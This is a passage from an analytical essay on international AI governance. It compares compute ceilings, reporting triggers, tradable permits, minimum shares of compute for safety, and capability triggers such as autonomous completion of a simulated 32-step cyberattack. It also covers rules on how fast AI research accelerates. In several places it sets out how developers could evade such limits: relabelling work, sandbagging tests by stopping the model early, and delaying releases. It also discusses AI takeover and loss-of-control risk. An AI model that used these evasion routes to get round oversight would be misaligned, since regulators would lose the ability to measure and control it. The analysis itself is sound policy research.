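The sum above may also overstate how far compute would have to fall. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), researchers trained models with old and new methods at different sizes and found that the largest gains depend on scale. The switch to the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 compute levels. For models trained with about 10^16 operations, ten years of progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies. As developers build larger models, an old invention yields larger gains, and the usual method counts this as new progress. Under a ceiling that kept models small, much of that progress would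 not occur. Data collected while compute was growing fivefold a year therefore cannot show how fast algorithms would improve under a limit.

### Fixed ceilings in draft treaties

Most proposals for treaties avoid this problem by setting a fixed number of raw operations and leaving someone to revise it. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), first posted in October 2023 ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit, recommends a global cap of 10^24 operations, which it describes as around the size of ChatGPT. Only a new international laboratory could train anything larger. To exceed a second, lower limit, which the paper leaves open, companies would first have to convince regulators that their model was safe. The laboratory would update the cap as algorithms improved.

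In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training above the same 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and would train under monitoring. Below 10^22, they would face no restrictions. The ceiling is low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and the authors think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. It would rule out new models on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Measured in raw operations, both would fall under Nardo's 2026 ceiling.

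Capability can still rise under a fixed limit on training operations, because algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer limited to 10^24 operations could, after 2.7 years, match a model that once took 2 × 10^25, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. After 5.7 years, it could match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations today, or after 3.5 years if efficiency grows sixfold a year.

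Scher and colleagues therefore propose to ban research that would make general AI more capable, as well as large training runs. They point out that without the research ban, a dangerous model would need less and less compute, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller chip clusters. The draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 high-end chips (of the H100 class, costing about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside monitored sites. If that allowance had to fall threefold every year, it would be less than one chip after three years. The research ban has no numerical limit. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which Scher and colleagues consider feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A country could thus stay under the common compute limit and still break the research ban, which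 is the more important part of the agreement.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that proposed thresholds for international oversight range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Their own "conditional" treaty gives no figure and leaves government AI safety institutes to choose one. The institutes would audit every model above the threshold during development and decide whether the risk was acceptable. If it wasn't, the country concerned would have to make the developer pause. The compute threshold would therefore only trigger an audit, and the institutes' judgment about risk would set the actual limit.

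### The EU and US triggers

The figures governments have adopted are also triggers. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above 10^26. A later federal rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, used the same number to identify models subject to controls (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Trump administration has since withdrawn both US measures.

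| Source | Operations | What happens above the number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 | Ban, except for an international laboratory | Proposed |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | Proposed |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban | Proposed |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Left to safety institutes | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Proposed |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra duties for the developer | In force |
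| Biden executive order | 10^26 | Reporting | Withdrawn |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publication and incident reports | In force |

Nardo's ceiling would let people say that a developer trained too large a model, but nobody can use the EU number that way because it is only a trigger.

Triggers and limits also call for opposite revisions over time, even if both are set at the same number. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed trigger covers more and more models. Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 by about mid-2025, and Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. For 10^26, Epoch AI projects about 30 models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators can respond by raising the trigger so that it stays near the frontier. But better algorithms let developers build more capable models under a fixed limit, so regulators who want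 to hold capability steady must keep lowering it.

### Gains that a compute count misses

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training, which teaches the model to predict text, has traditionally used most of the compute. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and, since 2024, to reason through problems at length. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 on less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

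Epoch AI explains how this was possible with rough figures. Under the old approach, a developer might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could deliver the same performance on top of only $20 million of pre-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI's move to GPT-5 would have counted as a move away from the limit under a ceiling on training operations.

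Epoch AI did not expect this to last. Expanding post-training took little extra compute only because post-training had been such a small part of the total, and at the rate developers were expanding it, the easy gains would run out in little more than a year. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If that pattern is general, new techniques weaken the link between compute and capability for a while, and then developers scale up those techniques too. A regulator who had set a ceiling just before such a shift would still have failed to anticipate a tenfold saving in compute.

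Developers can also improve results after training. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, so a developer can get better answers by letting it work for longer. The training total doesn't include that computation. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include post-training and the compute used when people run the model. Nardo includes post-training in the measure but doesn't mention compute from use.

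Distillation is harder to account for. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the large model's training. Suppose that Birch trains a model with 10^24 operations on text written by another model that took 5 × 10^26. If the larger figure counts, Birch is far over Nardo's ceiling for 2026, and so is anyone else who trains on that text, even a university with a few chips. If it doesn't count, Birch complies, even though its model could not have been so good without a training run far above the ceiling. Nardo adds the totals when a developer builds on an existing model or combines several into one. Training on another model's outputs is neither of these, so Birch complies on a literal reading.

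The compute count can also overstate a model's capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals, even though its pre-training was the largest known.

The final training run is also a small part of a developer's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with about $500 million of that going to the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, which produce better algorithms. A ceiling on each model does not restrict this spending, so a government that wanted to slow it would need a different kind of limit, such as one on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research.

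### Compute as a first filter

These objections are serious for a limit but less so for a trigger. If a harmless model exceeds a trigger, the developer loses some time and money on an audit, whereas a limit would prevent anyone from having the model at all. Scholefield and colleagues accept that compute is an imperfect measure but still call it the most effective "initial filter" for finding models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations can then examine what those models can do.

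The filter works mainly because training compute is easier to count than other measures. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers find several of the others, including the quality of the training data and the design of the model, hard to quantify. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, and a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model. Cloud providers already meter how much customers use them. Even where developers publish nothing, Epoch AI can often infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

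An error of that size is tolerable in a filter, since a regulator can investigate doubtful cases. (Besides its 33 models above 10^25, Epoch AI lists 22 that it cannot confidently place below that threshold.) Under Nardo's ceiling, the same error equals about 1.7 years of permitted growth. Outsiders could still tell with confidence that Grok 4 was over the ceiling, which it exceeds by a factor of 79, but not whether a developer aiming just below the ceiling had stayed under it.

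Distillation also weakens a limit that covers every developer less than it weakens a test of one model on its own, because the small model learns from the outputs of a large model that someone had to train. If every country enforced the ceiling, developers would have no new large models to copy, although they could keep copying those that already exist. But they could still find better algorithms or have models reason for longer without anyone exceeding the ceiling. A compute limit would therefore delay AI progress, probably by a few years at the rates above. The ceiling is clearly not enough on its own for the halt that Scher and colleagues want, which could last for decades.

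### A ceiling for each model or a total for the world

A ceiling per model has a great advantage over a carbon budget because nobody has to divide it. The same limit of 6.3 × 10^24 would apply to OpenAI, DeepSeek and a start-up in Nairobi. When a model exceeds the ceiling, analysts can attribute the breach to whoever trained it without needing a theory of fairness. The earlier dispute over Northland's and Southland's shares would not arise in that form, although rivals could still argue about whether the ceiling favoured those who already had large models.

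The ceiling limits the size of each training run but not total training compute. If Alder trains one model just below the ceiling and Birch trains fifty, both have complied. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that a single site could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, and expects another to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, 20 such runs take as much compute as about 67 runs at Nardo's 2026 ceiling. If people fear one model of unprecedented ability, the size of the largest run matters most. If they fear the pace of research, or many companies releasing risky models at once, they would want to limit the total.

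A world total has to be divided, and splitting it among only the best-known developers would leave out most of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Negotiators would have to decide what to do about all the other users, or define a narrower total that covered only the largest training runs.

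### Tradable permits

An auction would let developers divide a compute limit among themselves. Christoph's World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a system like the EU's carbon market. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap their total compute over some period. Developers would buy permits for their runs at auction and could trade them. The regulator would enforce the system with random audits and rising penalties. Some of the revenue could pay for auditors and infrastructure in poorer countries.

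Christoph adds a multiplier for risk, so a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for each unit of compute than one with weak safeguards. Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits and sets the multiplier at 0.5 for good safeguards and 2 for poor ones. For a run of 40 units, Alder, which has good safeguards, needs 20 permits, while Birch, which has poor ones, needs 80. Birch now has a strong financial reason to improve its safeguards, because good ones would cut its permit bill by three-quarters.

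But the cap no longer limits compute. In this example the 100 permits cover 80 units. If Birch improves and earns the lower multiplier, the same 100 permits cover 200 units. That may be a good trade if the safeguards reduce the risk as much as the multiplier implies. Christoph, however, argues for regulating compute because it is a physical quantity, whereas judging a model's capabilities is subjective. The multiplier depends on subjective evaluations of this kind, and developers would have billions of dollars at stake in the results.

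If only total compute were capped, trading would also allow the richest developer to buy most of the permits and train a model larger than any before it. Carbon markets don't have this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. But a single training run of 10^26 operations may produce abilities that none of ten runs of 10^25 would. A regulator worried about this would need to cap the compute used for each model as well as the total.

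Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm, and that developers might split up their workloads to stay below the permit threshold. He also recalls that EU regulators issued too many carbon permits at first, and prices crashed until they tightened the cap. Those regulators could at least check the cap against a known quantity of emissions. An AI regulator would also have to guess how much more each permitted operation would achieve by the end of the trading period.

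Another version would cap the production of machines instead of training. In "Plan A", a 2026 scenario by Larsen and colleagues, countries agree to cap their total production of computing hardware and robots, auction permits to produce them and let companies trade the permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats this as equivalent to a tax on capital that pays for a universal income, since the proceeds would go to citizens. The tax would be relatively hard to evade because companies must buy the permits before they build anything. Counting new chips is also simpler than deciding which training runs are high-stakes. But a cap on yearly production still lets the total number of working chips grow while new chips outnumber those that wear out. If factories may make ten million chips a year and each lasts five years, the total keeps rising until it reaches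 fifty million.

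## A common share of compute or money for safety

A common target can also be a percentage of each company's resources, such as a quarter of its compute for safety research. NATO's target for defence spending and the UN's target for foreign aid are both shares of national income. Like a ceiling on each model, a percentage applies to every company directly, so nobody has to divide a world total among them. The target can be a minimum share for safety or a maximum share for capabilities research, which makes models more capable.

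The drawback is that a share measures effort, not safety. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In one version, the company has a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of its AI if it carries on as usual. Moving some compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts this to 51 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, a shift that leaves customers equally worse off cuts it to 14 percent. These figures depend on assumed risks and aren't forecasts, but they show how two companies could make the same effort and leave very different levels of risk.

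### The one-third call and OpenAI's 20 percent

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This was a recommendation, so it did not commit any company to spending that share. "Ethical use" is also broad enough that a company could count much of its ordinary work towards that share.

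As Gan recounts, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping superintelligent AI under control. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it never received the promised share.

The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because the 20 percent applied only to compute that OpenAI had already secured. If a company's compute grows tenfold, 20 percent of the old total is only 2 percent of the new one. To check the promise, outsiders would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had in 2023 and how much of it went to this work.

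### Larsen and Dean's limit on capabilities research

A proposal from November 2026 would make companies publish figures of this kind and then limit one of them. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Their disclosure system has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, how many chip-hours it took and what code, data or model it used.
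2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs, using both AI and human reviewers. Any job that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
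4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

At first, the company would publish the figures in the framework that SB 53 requires. Larsen and Dean want to move them as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulator's reports, where misreporting would carry real liability.

They give two invented examples, one for a company today and one for a company that has shifted its compute.

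| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The limit would restrict the first two rows, whose combined share falls from 66 to 20 percent. The "before" column roughly matches the one real figure that Gan cites, which comes from a leading developer. In its 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending was not for serving paying customers, compared with 79 percent in the example.

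Before the shift, safety and other non-capabilities work takes 4 of the 68 points the company spends on R&D, or 6 percent. Afterwards it takes 11 of 30, or 37 percent, which would pass the one-third mark if we applied that mark to compute instead of budgets. Most of the increase comes from shrinking capabilities research. Of the 46 points the company takes from capabilities research, 32 go to customers and only 7 to safety and other non-capabilities research.

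Larsen and Dean's central estimate assumes a stricter limit than the example, a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion," a period when AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. They consider a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

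A simpler calculation than theirs shows how a cap could cause a delay of about this length. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so less compute means slower progress, but not in proportion. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a company cuts its research share from 66 to 15 percent and nothing else changes, its speed falls to:

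(15 ÷ 66)^0.45 ≈ 0.51

Research would therefore run at about half speed. But the company's total compute keeps growing, so 15 percent of it supports more research every month. Gan's model assumes that compute doubles every six months and uses an exponent of 0.5. With those assumptions, work that would have taken 18 months takes about 27, a delay of nine months. The delay is about six months if the exponent is 0.25 and about eleven if it is 0.75. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year is therefore plausible but slightly above this range.

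The limit also needs an accurate audit. According to the proposal's website, the basic disclosure system would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, Larsen and Dean expect to keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reports 15 percent could be using 21. The audit would still easily catch a company that had stayed at 66 percent, but it would be far less useful for enforcing a minimum for safety, since the error is larger than the 4 percent in the "before" column.

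In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor must check that the company uses its visible compute as it claims and make sure that it has no hidden compute. Checking for hidden compute is hard to avoid even with other kinds of rules, because a company can break almost any restriction on AI research by using chips that nobody monitors.

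One such alternative is a deployment lag, under which a company may use only models at least, say, nine months old to do AI research. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as roughly equal to lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more long-term benefits.

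California's SB 27 would impose such a cap from April 2027, but the bill leaves the percentage and the length of the lag blank. It would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. A state office could also set a minimum share for safety. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill but object that each developer could measure its own operations by whichever method gives the lowest share. Independent checks would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. If companies measure their shares differently, a common percentage has much the same weakness as the thresholds they write for themselves in their safety frameworks.

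### 25 percent for safety at 205 points

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, proposes that companies commit at least a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score built from many benchmarks. The share would then rise with further gains. The author calls the 25% figure "obviously, not enough" but thinks companies could accept it and that it would set a precedent for stricter measures.

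The 205 comes from a comparison of two disasters. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl nuclear accident at $700 billion. For AI, ptd uses the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which is "arguably" the most damaging AI attack so far, and puts the damage at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every five points, because a five-point rise used to correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete. Taking $4.5 billion, the middle of the range, gives:

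700 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 156 ≈ 2^7.28, and 169 + 5 × 7.28 ≈ 205

The size of the theft hardly affects the result. *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a slightly higher loss, which would lower the trigger only to 203. The assumption that danger doubles every five points matters more. The trigger would be 191 if danger doubled every three points, and 242 if it doubled every ten. ptd admits that the five-point assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate. Even if it were right, the deadline would fall when an AI attack could already do as much damage as Chernobyl, which seems late for a safety measure.

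According to ptd's lower-bound estimate, nuclear plants often spend 20 to 30 percent of capital costs on safety, and the 25 percent figure is the midpoint of that range. This is a weak basis for the number, partly because the share is hard to measure. The Cato Institute's *Would carbon tax rejuvenate nuclear energy* says it is difficult to separate the effect of regulation on nuclear costs from that of poor management and design decisions, and that nobody knows whether the extra regulation was cost-effective.

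Plants with very different hazards can spend similar shares of their capital costs on controlling them. When American coal plants had to install scrubbers to clean their exhaust, the scrubbers added 26 percent to capital costs, according to *Economics of nuclear power*. That is about 21 percent of the new total, which is within ptd's range for nuclear plants, although a coal plant cannot melt down. The share depends on what the equipment costs as well as on how dangerous the plant is.

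Nuclear engineers also start from a requirement, such as keeping the reactor cool if the power fails, and pay whatever it costs to meet it. The safety standard determines the share of the cost that goes to safety. An AI company that started from the 25 percent would have no such standard for judging when its models were safe enough.

A minimum for safety also leaves open which other work must shrink. In Gan's standard scenario, a company spends 50 percent of its compute on capabilities research, 5 percent on safety and 45 percent on customers, and its models reach the end of the dangerous period in 18 months. If the company raises safety to 25 percent by taking 20 points from customers, more capable models still arrive on the same dates. If it takes the 20 points from capabilities research, the same formula puts the end of the period at about 21 months, three months later.

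The effect of a safety minimum depends on the rest of the rule. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier AI Futures Project plan, also suggests 25 percent for safety, but it would require companies to give another 70 percent to customers. That would leave 5 percent for capabilities research and everything else. The plan would adjust the minimums as models improved, using a measure such as the ECI.

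ptd's trigger also comes late by the standards of Gan's model, in which early safety research is worth more because the knowledge protects against all the danger still to come. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI will outperform top human experts at about 210 points, only five above the trigger.

### Growing the total and relabelling work

Suppose Birch has 100 units of compute and uses 60 of them for capabilities research. Under a 15 percent cap, it must cut this to 15. But if its total grows to 400 units, which takes a year at the rate in Gan's scenario, 15 percent is 60 units again. Birch then complies while doing as much capabilities research as before the cap. The cap still has an effect, since at its old share Birch would be using 240 units.

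Regulators could prevent this by adding a limit in chip-hours, but they would then have to divide a total among the companies, which a percentage was supposed to avoid. If Birch only pads its total with idle chips, auditors can instead simply leave those chips out of the calculation. In Larsen and Dean's second example, this raises the capabilities share from 20 to 21.5 percent.

Relabelling is harder to catch. Suppose Alder must use 25 percent of its compute for safety but uses only 5 percent. Another 20 percent goes to a project that makes models more reliable on long tasks. If Alder starts calling that project safety research, it can report 25 percent, although its use of compute hasn't changed. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, the project wouldn't count as safety research, since a more reliable model is also more capable.

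Their random sample lets outsiders check for mislabelled work. A project's chance of being chosen depends on how much compute it uses, so about 24 of 30 descriptions would come from Alder's relabelled work. If only 2 of Alder's 25 units were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have about an 8 percent chance (0.92^30) of missing them, and two reports in a row would have less than a 1 percent chance of both missing them. This assumes that an auditor can recognise a mislabelled project from its description. Gan points out that telling safety research from capabilities research is harder than detecting compute, and that genuine safety research can also advance capabilities.

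Under the strict definition, safety work that also improves models counts against the 15 percent cap, so a company that wants to do more of it must cut other capabilities research. Lifland and colleagues avoid having to classify the work by requiring companies to publish all the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. Alder could still count its reliability project, but its rivals could then copy the results for free. Even with publication, Alder could fill its quota with useless experiments, since they also use compute.

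## A common capability limit

A capability standard judges a company by what its models can do, regardless of how much compute or money went into them. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model that could carry out an entire simulated cyberattack without human help, but only OpenAI had a formal threshold for its model to cross.

Both models had taken The Last Ones, a test from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The test simulates a 32-step attack on an undefended corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

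OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" under its safety framework. It then added safeguards, opened a special access programme for trusted users and published the test results. Mythos Preview also fitted OpenAI's description of "High", but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so no part of the policy took effect. According to Epoch AI, the version Anthropic released went to participants in Project Glasswing, a restricted programme. But Anthropic took this precaution at its own discretion, and outsiders could not point to a rule that required it.

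### One complete run as a trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for such cases. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete The Last Ones at all under a fixed budget and test setup. Both April models would have met this condition.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (smaller budget) | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
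| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The proposed minimum is a trigger, and Anterola and colleagues say the result should not decide releases by itself. They put the line between zero and one completed attacks because no model before 2026 had completed one. Anyone who proposed a success rate of 5 percent instead would have to explain why it shouldn't be 3 or 10. The trigger doesn't depend on the paper's estimates of the expected harm from models that can complete the attack.

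However, a limit set at the first complete run gives little warning. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average and never finished. Two months later, Anthropic's next model finished most of its attempts. A regulator who also tracked the average number of steps completed would have had earlier warning.

Anterola and colleagues also suggest two higher triggers, one for models that can find unknown software flaws by themselves and one for models that can break into well-defended networks by themselves. They would test the two skills separately because models improve at them at different rates. By July 2026, they judged that AI systems had reached the first level for open-source software, where one group of AI agents had found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. They did not think any system had reached the second.

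### Why the test must be fixed in advance

A company that controlled the test could easily get a score of zero, for example by stopping the model early. Language models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and a token budget limits how long a model can work on a problem. In AISI's experiments, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. AISI expects Mythos Preview to do even better with more than 100 million. Anterola and colleagues therefore fix the budget at 100 million tokens. They also fix the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it, because a poor harness can make a good model perform worse.

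The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model has a 5 percent chance of completing the attack on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 40 percent in 10 attempts (1 − 0.95^10) and 92 percent in 50. Under the proposal, testers must register the number of attempts beforehand, so a company can't stop when the results suit it. The paper doesn't specify a number, although this choice largely determines how sensitive the trigger is.

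Anterola and colleagues also want to prevent a single lucky run from activating the trigger, so they calculate a range of plausible success rates from the results and require the bottom of that range to be above zero. But with the statistical method they specify, a single success meets this requirement, so it changes nothing. One success in 10 attempts, for instance, gives a range from about 0.3 to 45 percent. Testers could require two successes instead, but a model is unlikely to get through 32 steps by luck, so a false zero is the more serious danger.

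The rule should also specify which version of a model to test. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* attributes the figure of 6 to a newer version of the same model and gives GPT-5.5 a score of 3. Anterola and colleagues take their lower figure for GPT-5.5 from OpenAI's report. By AISI's figures, GPT-5.5 therefore tied with the earlier Mythos Preview. Epoch AI likewise found the early version very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the later one much stronger.

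Even 6 successes against 2 is weak evidence about which model is better. If two models were equally capable, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. This doesn't affect the trigger, because all these scores are above zero. But if a company can improve a model this much between versions, a single test before the first release isn't enough.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

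Anterola and colleagues propose a rule for AI that automates AI research. The rule is based on the speed of progress, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the same index ptd used for the proposed 205-point deadline for safety spending.

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how capable the model is and how hard the benchmark is:

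expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. Researchers look for the values of C, D and s that best fit a whole table of models' benchmark scores. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as they have enough benchmarks in common to link them.

Suppose two models have capabilities of 140 and 160. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, their expected scores are 27 and 73 percent. On one with a difficulty of 110 and the same steepness, they are 95 and 99 percent. Only the harder benchmark clearly distinguishes the two models. The index therefore remains useful as long as models have not mastered some of its benchmarks, and Epoch AI can add harder ones.

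The index's zero point and the size of its points are conventions, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80. The index also doesn't link a point to any amount of danger, so ptd had to assume a rate. Anterola and colleagues rely less on the index because they use only the rate at which scores change, and they cite evidence that this rate depends little on the choice of benchmarks. They considered METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, but by May 2026 the leading models could do nearly all of its tasks.

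### Five times the trend for three months

Under the proposed rule, a company exceeds the limit when AI makes its progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. To check this, an outsider divides the gain in ECI points between two of the company's leading models by the time between their releases. If the releases are less than three months apart, the outsider uses an earlier model as the starting point.

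The trend has to come from a fixed period in the past. If analysts kept updating it, each acceleration would raise the trend for the next comparison, and a company could become many times faster without ever exceeding the limit.

Anterola and colleagues applied the rule to Mythos Preview. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out only 61 days earlier, so they compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, which was 134 days older. They based the trend on two earlier Claude models released 357 days apart.

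- Earlier trend: (138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year
- Progress up to Mythos Preview: (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year
- Ratio: 2.66

Anthropic was therefore progressing much faster than its earlier trend, but not close to five times as fast. This conclusion is fairly robust. Anterola and colleagues could read the scores only approximately, but even if the recent gain were two points larger and the earlier one two points smaller, the ratio would be 3.4. It would be 3.3 if measured from Opus 4.6 instead.

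Anthropic calculates the index with its own selection of benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's public scores. This matters little when a company is compared with its own past, but regulators who wanted to set one ECI score as a limit for every company would first have to require them all to use the same benchmarks.

### Making two companies' rules comparable

The five-times rule comes from the companies' own policies, which describe the same concern differently. Anthropic's threshold is double the normal rate of progress, meaning two years' worth in one. OpenAI's is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time an equivalent improvement took in 2024, sustained "for several months". Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no figure.

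Anterola and colleagues compare the first two by asking how much extra progress each implies beyond the trend. If normal progress is r points a year and "several months" means three, the calculation is:

- Anthropic: (2r − r) × 1 year = r
- OpenAI: (5r − r) × 3/12 of a year = r

Both thresholds amount to one extra year of normal progress, even if progress is exponential. On Anthropic's earlier trend, a year of progress is about 16 points. Mythos Preview gained 16 points in 134 days. The trend would have produced 6 of those points, so 10 were extra. By this measure, it had gone about 60 percent of the way to the thresholds.

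The equivalence depends heavily on the meaning of "several". If it means six months, OpenAI's threshold requires twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's. The calculation also assumes that progress in 2024 was no faster than the average for 2018 to 2024. If it was faster, OpenAI's threshold is higher still.

Two rules can also require the same extra progress and still give different results for the same company. Suppose Alder progresses at three times the trend for a year. It gains about 33 extra points, twice the amount in the calculation above, and easily meets Anthropic's condition on speed. But it never reaches five times the trend, so it never crosses the common line.

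Anterola and colleagues chose OpenAI's version, the less demanding of the two, because they wanted a minimum that all three companies had already implicitly accepted. This choice makes the rule easier to adopt, but it also means the rule can't require more than the least demanding company has already promised. If AI research becomes dangerous at three times the normal speed, the rule would not prevent that danger even if every company complied.

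In the Mythos case, the ratio of 2.66 is already above Anthropic's factor of two. If that pace had continued, Anthropic would have gained the extra 16 points in about seven months. Its policy also requires that the acceleration could plausibly be due largely to automated research. If that condition is met, Anthropic could cross its own threshold long before the common one.

Anterola and colleagues based the cyber trigger on the test results rather than on the least demanding policy. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so a minimum based on that policy would have required nothing. Adopting the trigger would therefore give Anthropic a new duty.

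### What the speed rule can miss

A company can lower its measured speed by delaying a release. Suppose that Birch's new model scores 21 points more than its last one and is ready after 92 days. Measured against the trend used for Anthropic, that is 5.1 times the normal rate, which exceeds the limit. If Birch holds the same model back for another six weeks, the figure falls to 3.5, which is within the limit. Meanwhile, Birch's researchers can use the model internally, which could speed up their work. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to count from the date when a model becomes available internally. Outsiders often don't know that date, so auditors might have to establish it.

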